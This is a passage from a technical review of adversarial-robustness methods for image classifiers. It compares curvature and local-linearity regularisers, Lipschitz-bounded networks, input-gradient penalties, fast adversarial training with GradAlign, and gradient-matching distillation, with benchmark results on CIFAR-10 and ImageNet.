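The direction z matters because the gradient difference measures curvature along z only. Covering all 3,072 directions would take far more computation, but for most images the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, and the gradient points roughly along the direction of strongest curvature. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The estimated curvature over all directions also fell during training with CURE.

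The step h has to be finite because a ReLU network's logits bend only at the kinks, which only a finite step can cross. Measuring curvature at a single point can also miss how a smooth function bends nearby. The function 1 − 2 sin⁴(πx/0.1) drops from 1 to −1 between training points, as the cosine does, but its slope and curvature are both zero at x = 0 and x = 0.1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for the CURE regulariser, compared with about ten for a strong attack in adversarial training. But the weight update must also differentiate through both gradients. By Etmann's way of counting, a network with L layers therefore needs 8L − 2 operations per step. For 18 layers that is 142, compared with 35 for ordinary training and 395 for adversarial training with a ten-step attack. CURE also needs only 20 epochs (passes through the training data) because it starts from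 a trained network.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE raised the ResNet's accuracy under PGD-20 from 0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%. A larger, wide ResNet reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. With CURE, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 81.2% for the ResNet and 83.1% for the wide ResNet. A 100-step PGD attack lowered the CURE-trained wide ResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%.

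Those checks mostly held up. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on two CURE networks and measured robust accuracies of 38.5% and 33.7%, compared with the reported 41.4% and 36.3%. Several other defences in the same test lost more than 20 points. Low curvature therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced curvature with a direct measure of how straight the loss is. For each allowed change Δ, the Taylor expansion predicts a loss of ℓ(x) + Δ · ∇ℓ(x). Let γ be the largest gap between this prediction and the true loss over all allowed changes. Then

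|ℓ(x + Δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |Δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ

This follows from adding and subtracting the predicted change. If no second derivative nearby exceeds C in size, γ is at most ½Cr². γ is defined without second derivatives, so it also applies to functions with kinks, and it depends on the whole permitted region rather than one direction.

Training with their local linearity regulariser (LLR) works as follows:

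1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Take a few gradient steps that widen the gap between the true loss and the straight-line prediction. Call the result Δ*.
3. Minimise ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|Δ* · ∇ℓ(x)|, where γ is the gap at Δ*, and λ and μ are weights.

The last step needs double backpropagation, because both penalties contain the input gradient. Qin and colleagues used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

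The search for Δ* resembles the attack in adversarial training, but it can be much shorter. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps made the loss surface jagged, with a gap γ of about 10, and accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. With four or more steps, γ was about 0.1 and accuracy about 46%. Training on the γ penalty alone gave 44.5% accuracy with two search steps, but only 1.6% with one.

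On ImageNet, LLR needed only two search steps, while adversarial training used 30. Training a 152-layer ResNet on 128 TPU cores took 7 hours with LLR and 36 with adversarial training. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the LLR network had 47.0% accuracy under attack and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for the adversarially trained network. The accuracies under attack may be somewhat too high, because they were measured on 1,000 images with a weaker attack than the strongest one used on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, both networks had about 6% accuracy under attack, and the LLR network's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

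Qin and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each method, for perturbations of up to 8/255. TRADES, in the table, is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly weights clean accuracy against robustness. The stronger attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Standard strong attack (%) | Every wrong class as goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
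| TRADES | 88.11 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

Adversarial training lost 5.5 points and LLR lost 2.1 when the attack became stronger. LLR's smaller drop is consistent with a straighter loss surface.

Penalising γ accounts for much of the robustness, but the gradient term also contributes. Removing the gradient term lowered robust accuracy from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 with a slightly smaller network, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy, a small γ also keeps the gradient term small, up to an approximation error, which helps explain why penalising γ alone works fairly well.

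Under AutoAttack, LLR scored 52.84%, almost the same as the 52.81% that Qin and colleagues had reported. It was the only one of 49 deterministic models whose reported robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower, partly because their own attack had been unusually thorough, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Adversarial training has since reached 74%, with a model trained on 300 million generated images (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). The LLR network had no such data, so the gap does not show which objective is better.

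### Networks with a built-in slope bound

CURE and LLR constrain the loss near the training images, while a Lipschitz constant L applies everywhere. Moving any input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. With L = 1, a cosine with the same period as the one above could have an amplitude of at most 0.016.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. For 18 linear layers that each stretch vectors by at most a factor of 2, the bound is 2¹⁸, or 262,144, even if the network is nowhere that steep.

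Estimating the steepest slope from samples is less pessimistic but still greatly underestimates robustness. For their most strongly penalised ImageNet network, Finlay and Oberman estimated from the steepest slope that an attacker would have to move an image by 0.26 on average. Using each image's own gradient and the linearisation error raised the estimate to 1.23, closer to the 1.75 that their attacks needed.

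Lipschitz-bounded architectures avoid this problem by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. Most use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to get such matrices:

- Add a penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonality, which they then satisfy only approximately.
- Compute the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a valid matrix.
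- Use an optimiser that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a transformer needs a modified version.

If L is known, a single forward pass is enough to guarantee that sufficiently small changes to the input won't flip the network's decision. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest output and the next highest. The difference between two outputs can change by at most √2·L per unit of input distance, so no change shorter than M/(√2·L) can flip the decision. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but an input change of length about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. The network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but no change shorter than 0.24 can flip its decision.

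The largest recent result is in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trains networks with up to 2 billion weights. This is possible because the optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal and the network mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some values sideways instead of using convolutions. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image within the stated distance will alter the classification.

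| Data | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Guaranteed distance | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 0.14 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 0.14 | 81.7 |
| The same network | 512 million | 92.7 | 0.42 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 0.14 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger distance | 2 billion | 41.0 | 1 | 22.4 |

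The ImageNet result at distance 1 is 8 points better than the previous best of this kind, but the best clean accuracy in the table is almost 28 points below the 84.8% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured for an ordinary Swin-B. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.4%.

The guaranteed Euclidean distances are also short compared with 1.74, the farthest a CIFAR-10 image can move when each colour value may change by up to 8/255. Other certification methods usually work better against such per-value limits, but they too lower clean accuracy considerably, according to De Palma (2026) in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

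A low slope bound reduces accuracy because it limits how quickly the outputs can change between classes. Suppose two images of different classes are 0.5 apart. With a slope bound of L = 1, the difference between the outputs for those two classes can change by at most 0.71 from one image to the other. If the network classifies both images correctly by the same margin, that margin is at most 0.35, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of at most 59%.

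In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks with different bounds on the Lipschitz constant L and found that confidence matched accuracy best at a bound of about 32. The network with a bound of 1 was much less accurate. Multiplying a trained network's outputs by a constant can correct its confidence but not its robustness, because the margin and L grow by the same factor and the guaranteed distance stays the same.

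The guarantee also depends on correct arithmetic. A common method for computing the most a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the guaranteed distance too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test that exploited flaws in one published certifier. The certifier reported that a model was robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

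Even an exactly calculated L can give false guarantees, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while the network rounds its calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that someone who controls the weights can exploit the rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard distances. To fix this, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant and adds a bound on how far rounding can shift the outputs.

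## How does an input-gradient penalty compare with adversarial training?

A gradient-norm penalty and adversarial training with a one-step attack are the same objective to a first approximation. They differ when the loss is nonlinear within the attacker's perturbation limit, and multi-step adversarial training then has the advantage.

### The first-order link

Let g be the loss gradient at an input x, and let an attacker change each component of x by at most e. By the Taylor expansion, a change Δ raises the loss by about Δ · g, which is the sum of the products Δᵢgᵢ. Each product is largest when Δᵢ has size e and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals e|gᵢ|. The largest predicted rise is therefore

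e (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and each input value can change by at most e = 0.1. The worst change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.08. If e instead limits the total length of the change, the worst change points along g and the predicted rise is e|g|, about 0.055.

Random noise does much less harm than an adversarial change of the same size, because its effects partly cancel. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have the same size, the worst change raises the loss by about 55 times the typical effect of moving each input value up or down at random by the same amount.

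The attack that makes the worst change in a single step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training on FGSM examples minimises ℓ(x + Δ), which is approximately

ℓ(x) + e (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

To first order, adversarial training with attacks of size e minimises the task loss plus a gradient-norm penalty with λ = e. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved a version in which training averages the loss on the original and attacked inputs, which makes λ = e/2. If the attack is limited by the Euclidean length of the change, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the gradient.

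FGSM training also takes the same number of operations as training with the gradient penalty by double backpropagation, 4L − 1 by Etmann's way of counting. It runs a forward and a backward pass to find Δ, then another of each to update the weights. It needs no second derivatives because ℓ(x + Δ) − ℓ(x) is a finite difference of the loss, like the one Finlay and Oberman used, but with a step as large as the attack.

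Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using small convolutional networks. They trained some networks with gradient penalties, some on one-step adversarial examples and some on seven-step PGD examples, each at many strengths. All three approaches gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and a network's average gradient size almost determined its vulnerability, regardless of training method. However, their test attack could change each colour value by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

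They also found that, at initialisation, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same change per colour value should have about seven times the effect. This dependence on input size remained after training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to up to 256 pixels a side, unless regularisation was strong. They found too that, as training went on, the average gradient shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, so a small training penalty does not guarantee small gradients on new images.

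### Where the approximation fails

The first-order formula leaves out curvature. Suppose we add the term 12Δ₂Δ₃ to the loss in the three-input example. The gradient at x is still (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), so the gradient penalty is unchanged. But the FGSM perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) now lowers the loss, since the change is 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04. PGD with steps of 0.01 recomputes the gradient at each step, and after 12 steps it reaches (0.1, −0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.18 higher than at x.

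With e = 0.01, the same curvature hardly matters. The formula gives a rise of 0.008, and the true maximum rise is 0.0072. The error grows with the square of the step, so the penalty is a good substitute for adversarial training only when e is small or the loss is nearly linear.

### Early gradient and Jacobian penalties

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived Drucker and Le Cun's squared loss-gradient penalty as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters. The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks, and at large perturbations they usually did better than networks trained on FGSM examples. But they seemed vulnerable to examples made with their own gradients. Those examples also fooled all the other networks.

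Ross and Doshi-Velez argued that some of the mistakes networks make on adversarial examples are reasonable. In a pilot study, they showed 11 people digits that an attack had altered until a network misclassified them. People agreed with the network's label for 16.4% of the examples made for the penalised network and 2.0% of those made for an ordinary one. The penalty slightly more than doubled the time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

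Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the size of the logits' whole Jacobian instead. They trained the network normally and then added the penalty in a second phase, which gave higher accuracy than using it from the start. They justified the penalty with a first-order estimate that an attacker must move an image by at least the margin between the top two logits divided by √2 times the size of the Jacobian. This resembles the guarantee for Lipschitz-bounded networks, but it is not a guarantee because it uses the slope at one point instead of a bound that holds everywhere.

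Robustness was measured with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that crosses a class boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed, as a share of the image's norm, was 1.21% for the ordinary network, 1.23% with adversarial training, 1.43% with a loss-gradient penalty and 3.42% with the Jacobian penalty. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training raised it to 6.03%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 89% in every case.

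The penalties looked better than adversarial training in these comparisons, but both groups used FGSM-style training as the baseline, not the PGD training that Mądry and colleagues had published in 2017, and neither reported accuracy under PGD attacks. Under stronger attacks, Finlay and Oberman's penalised CIFAR-10 network was much less accurate than a PGD-trained network at 8/255. At least Jakubovitz and Giryes's networks also used ReLU, and double backpropagation through ReLU misses part of the weight update. The 2024 experiments below suggest that this mattered a great deal.

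### A penalised transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to the simplest form of the penalty and applied it to Swin-B, whose activations are smooth. They started from weights already trained on ImageNet and trained for 100 more epochs on unmodified images. With g measured on the original colour scale, their objective is

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 e (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

where e = 4/255. Dividing by 0.8 gives a penalty weight of 1.5e. By the first-order link, this corresponds to one-step adversarial training at 6/255, a stronger setting than the limit they tested at.

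They compared the result with three-step PGD training, using the recipe that then held the best ImageNet results. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.749 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 5 | 1.848 |
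| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 8 | 2.943 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy and had slightly higher clean accuracy. Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the task weight to 0.6 increased its robust accuracy to 52.48% but cut its clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

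PGD-3 training uses eight passes, a forward and a backward pass for each of the three attack steps and for the weight update. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not break down the five passes for the penalty, but Etmann's higher count, 5L − 2, is consistent with that number. In that count, one forward and one backward pass produce the input gradient, two more passes differentiate the penalty, and a fifth backpropagates the task loss separately. The measured times agree with this count.

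How much computation the penalty saves depends on which form of adversarial training it is compared with. Two-step PGD training, which the experiment did not include, would take six passes, only one more than the penalty. FGSM training would take four, but it is unstable on this network, as described below.

### Why smooth activations matter

To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU activations in a trained ResNet-50 with one of two smooth activations, GELU or SiLU. This reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so they retrained each version for three epochs, including the ReLU one for a fair comparison. They then trained copies for 50 epochs with either the penalty or PGD-3 adversarial training.

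| Activation | Penalty: clean (%) | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) | Adversarial training: clean (%) | Adversarial training: AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty and by one point under adversarial training. This is probably because double backpropagation through ReLU ignores how the weights and biases move the kinks, and in a deep network that movement may cause most of the change in the gradient. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its finite steps cross kinks.

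The ReLU network lost its clean accuracy, which suggests that the optimiser could not handle a penalty this strong. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did train stably with a finite-difference penalty, though they gained less robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training also collapsed on networks with smooth activations if they used a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate at the start, when the gradients change size quickly.

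### Is the robustness real?

Gradient masking is an obvious worry with a gradient penalty, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalised Swin-B:

- AutoAttack already includes an attack that uses no gradients. Adding its two optional attacks lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.08 points, and doubling the number of steps lowered it by 0.02.
- Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised one with 63.59% accuracy, while a 100-step PGD attack on the penalised network itself left it with 54%. If its own gradients misled the attack, the borrowed examples should have done more damage.
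- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation limit rose, as it should when an attack is working.

These are convincing for a standard network with no unusual components. The defence that combines many noisy copies of an image, whose robustness AutoAttack had badly overestimated, was much harder to attack.

The penalty falls further behind adversarial training as perturbations get larger. The gap is 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, and it keeps growing beyond that but stays below ten points up to 32/255. The small gaps may understate the penalty's disadvantage, because the adversarially trained network was trained on perturbations of 4/255, and one trained on 1/255 might do better at that size.

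The penalised and adversarially trained networks had almost the same loss gradient and curvature at the images themselves. The average length of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The largest second derivative of the loss averaged 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with about a million for the ordinary network. But along the path from an image to its adversarial example, the gradient and the curvature both grew faster in the penalised network. Its loss was also less linear across the whole region of permitted perturbations. One would expect this failure from a penalty that acts only at the training points.

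Penalising the gradient at adversarial examples instead of at the original images narrowed the difference. After one epoch, the adversarially trained Swin-B's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, while its clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%. This method loses the saving in compute because it also has to run the attack.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using an 18-layer ResNet. The penalised network had 77.7% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the ImageNet one because the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is low for the architecture. Other researchers had reached about 82% with PGD training.

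### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training is close to a gradient penalty and needs no second derivatives, but it can fail abruptly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this when they trained Swin-B on FGSM examples from a random starting point. At epoch 43 the network was only 0.8 points less robust than the penalised one, but its robustness then collapsed. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and less than 10% under PGD.

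In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) studied the same failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, an 18-layer ResNet's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation limit, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

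Training minimises the loss at the point FGSM picks. The network can do this by becoming less sensitive to changes in the input, as intended, or by bending the loss surface so that the point FGSM picks is no longer harmful. The three-input example shows the second outcome. With the term 12Δ₂Δ₃, the FGSM change lowers the loss, but the worst-case loss is higher than without it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it does not require depth. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise enough to switch many of its ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

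A common remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts help because they shorten the average change, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. Earlier work had credited the greater variety of training examples, but PGD training worked just as well when they forced every change to the full size allowed. When training stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for random starts. Random starts worked only up to a limit of 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

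### GradAlign

GradAlign, the regulariser that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, uses gradient matching to keep the loss straight enough for FGSM. The training objective is

ℓ(x + Δ) + λ (1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)))

where Δ is the FGSM change and each component of η is random, between −e and e. The target gradient comes from the network itself at a nearby point, as in the curvature regulariser CURE. GradAlign matches only the direction of the gradients, however, and picks the nearby point at random.

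GradAlign depends only on the direction of input gradients, so it does not make them smaller. Accordingly, robustness did not improve significantly when Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GradAlign without FGSM examples. It makes the one-step attack reliable, and training on the resulting adversarial examples provides the robustness.

An 18-layer ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 five times with each method, for 30 epochs per run, and attacked with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points. The compute column gives the number of passes relative to FGSM training, except for GradAlign, where it gives the measured slowdown.

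| Training | Compute | Clean, 8/255 (%) | Robust, 8/255 (%) | Clean, 16/255 (%) | Robust, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 3 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| PGD-2 | 1.5 | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| PGD-10 | 5.5 | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at every perturbation limit tested, including 32/255. Evaluation with AutoAttack confirmed that the robustness was real, with robust accuracy of 44.5% at 8/255, compared with 42.8% for FGSM training with random starts.

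At 8/255, though, PGD-2 was slightly more robust than FGSM with GradAlign and needed about half the compute, so the regulariser is useful only where methods that need less compute collapse. At 16/255, PGD-2 averaged 9.9% robust accuracy, with large differences between runs, and adding GradAlign raised this to 29.8%. On SVHN, PGD-2 likewise did better than FGSM with GradAlign at 8/255 and worse at 12/255.

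On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. GradAlign made almost no difference to its robustness and tripled the training time. The FGSM-trained Swin-B did collapse at 4/255, which suggests that collapse depends on the architecture or on how long training lasts.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM training with either a squared gradient penalty or CURE. At 8/255, both prevented the collapse and gave robust accuracy within one percentage point of GradAlign's. At 16/255, CURE reached 25.4% robust accuracy, while the gradient penalty averaged 13.6%, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. They argue that GradAlign does better because it does not penalise the size of the gradient. A penalty strong enough to keep the loss nearly linear at a large perturbation limit also has to flatten it, which interferes with learning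 the task.

Later methods keep the idea and drop the double backpropagation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that matching the logits at the two points instead of the gradients halves GradAlign's training time and gives better results. Removing the matching term as well, and only adding random noise to the image before the FGSM step, was also enough to prevent the collapse. Rocamora and colleagues proposed another substitute in 2023, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used as a measure of straightness. It takes two random points near the image and a third point on the line between them, and penalises

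(α ℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − α) ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂))²

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. The expression is zero if the loss is linear near x, and computing it takes only loss values, so ordinary backpropagation can train it. The same pressure towards a straight loss therefore does not require matching gradients at all.

### Current standing

In April 2026, adversarially trained networks still held the top two places for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The first had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The second adds an operation to the same trained network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation, so the addition did not make the network more robust.

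The CIFAR-100 ranking at RobustBench is similar. Its top entry, trained with 50 million generated images, reaches 42.66% robust accuracy, and none of the 38 entries has a title that describes an input-gradient penalty. Part of the lead may come from data and network size, since none of the penalised networks above trained on anywhere near that many extra images.

In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet at 4/255, the best Swin-B trained with a gradient penalty reached 52.48% robust accuracy. Adversarial training reached 56.16% with Swin-B, 3.7 points higher, and 59.56% with the larger Swin-L, 7.1 points higher.

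## Does copying a robust model's input gradients copy its robustness?

A student that matches a robust teacher's input gradients on ordinary images gains some robustness, but usually much less than the teacher has. The methods with the best AutoAttack results also train on adversarial examples.

Adversarial training multiplies the computation in every training step, while robust networks that others have trained are free to download. If matching the input gradients of one of these networks also copied its robustness, we could train a robust student without running any attacks.

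### Input gradient adversarial matching

Chan and colleagues tested this idea with the discriminator from the first section, a second network that learns to tell the teacher's input gradients from the student's. They call the method input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). "Adversarial" refers to the contest between the student and the discriminator, since the student never trains on adversarial examples. Training has four steps:

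1. Take a network that has already gone through adversarial training on another task, such as Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). Freeze its weights, replace the last layer, and train the new layer on ordinary images from the target task for 5 to 10 epochs. This is the teacher.
2. For each batch of ordinary images, compute the loss gradients of the teacher and the student.
3. Update the discriminator, a small convolutional network, on these gradients. It gets one update for every five or ten updates of the student.
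4. Update the student by double backpropagation on the task loss, the discriminator term and the squared distance between the two gradients.

The teacher and the student can take images of different sizes. A Tiny-ImageNet teacher takes 64 by 64 pixel images, so Chan and colleagues enlarged the 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images by interpolation. Interpolation is linear, so backpropagating through it gives the teacher's gradient at the original size.

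The discriminator receives a gradient without its image, so it can make the student's gradients as a group resemble the teacher's but cannot ensure that each image has the right one. Suppose the teacher's gradients are (1, 0) for one image and (0, 1) for another, and the student's are swapped. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, even though the squared distance between the student's and teacher's gradients is 2 for each image. Chan and colleagues prove that the discriminator term is at its minimum when the gradients match, but the swapped gradients reach the same minimum.

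The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. The students and the adversarially trained network have the same architecture.

| Network | Clean (%) | PGD-5 (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher with a new last layer | 77.2 | 33.9 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| IGAM, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| IGAM, images padded | 87.9 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
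| IGAM, images enlarged by a learned layer | 93.2 | 58.8 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Adversarial training with 7-step PGD | 87.3 | 55.5 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The best student's accuracy under PGD-100 was within 2.3 points of an adversarially trained model's, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. An IGAM epoch took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for adversarial training. The 347 seconds include part of the time spent refitting the teacher's last layer, but not the teacher's adversarial training, so the method saves time only if a suitable teacher already exists.

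### How strong is the evidence for IGAM?

The student with the learned enlargement layer looked like the most robust network in the table under PGD-5, but its accuracy was 40 points lower when the attack took 100 steps. It was still falling between 50 and 100 steps, from 22.4% to 18.7%, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. The student with interpolated images lost only half a point over the same range, which is more reassuring.

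One student had a teacher trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). After refitting, the teacher classified only 33.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 0.12% under the PGD-20 attack. The student reached 93.6% and 43.5%. It cannot have copied robustness that the teacher lacked on this task. The student's accuracy under attack also fell by 13 points when the attack went from 10 to 20 steps, and the reported tests stop at 20, so the 43.5% is probably too high.

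Chan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or any other gradient-free attack, so even the 43.0% of the best student remains provisional.

They also measured each matching term's contribution on CIFAR-100, using a robust CIFAR-10 network as the teacher. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 3.9% with the squared distance alone, 16.0% with the discriminator alone, and 21.7% with both, compared with 23.5% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% with the squared distance alone to 62.4% with both terms.

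This suggests that the discriminator accounts for most of the effect, but the comparison may understate what the squared distance can do. At the weight used here (10), the squared distance barely changed the network, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary training. The paper's own search over settings gave a weight of 200 for other pairs of tasks.

### Gradient alignment without a discriminator

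Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, dropped the discriminator. They trained the student on ordinary images to fit the labels and to match the teacher's outputs and loss gradients. They compared this with adversarial distillation, in which the student trains on adversarial examples to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the unmodified images.

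The CIFAR-10 student was a MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and the attack was PGD-20:

| Training | Clean (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (adversarially trained wide ResNet) | 84.9 | 72.3 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.6 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary distillation and gradient alignment | 93.0 | 30.2 | 17.8 |
| Adversarial distillation | 91.7 | 49.5 | 20.7 |
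| Adversarial distillation and alignment at clean images | 92.2 | 53.5 | 25.9 |
| Adversarial distillation and alignment at attacked images | 90.7 | 52.6 | 27.5 |

Gradient alignment tripled the robust accuracy of ordinary distillation at 8/255 and did not reduce clean accuracy. Shao and colleagues call the result comparable to adversarial distillation, which is true at 8/255, but at 4/255 adversarial distillation was 19 points better. Every student was far less robust than the teacher.

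The ImageNet experiments used AutoAttack on 1,000 images, with a ResNet-50 teacher adversarially trained at 4/255 and a ResNet-18 student. When each colour value could change by 0.3% of its range (about 0.8/255), the teacher kept 42.5% accuracy and the student 31.9%. At 1% (about 2.6/255), the teacher kept 30.0% and the student 3.9%. Larger students did better in the PGD tests. A ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, kept its clean accuracy of about 77.7% after fine-tuning with alignment, and its accuracy under the 0.3% attack rose from 6.0% to 32.6%.

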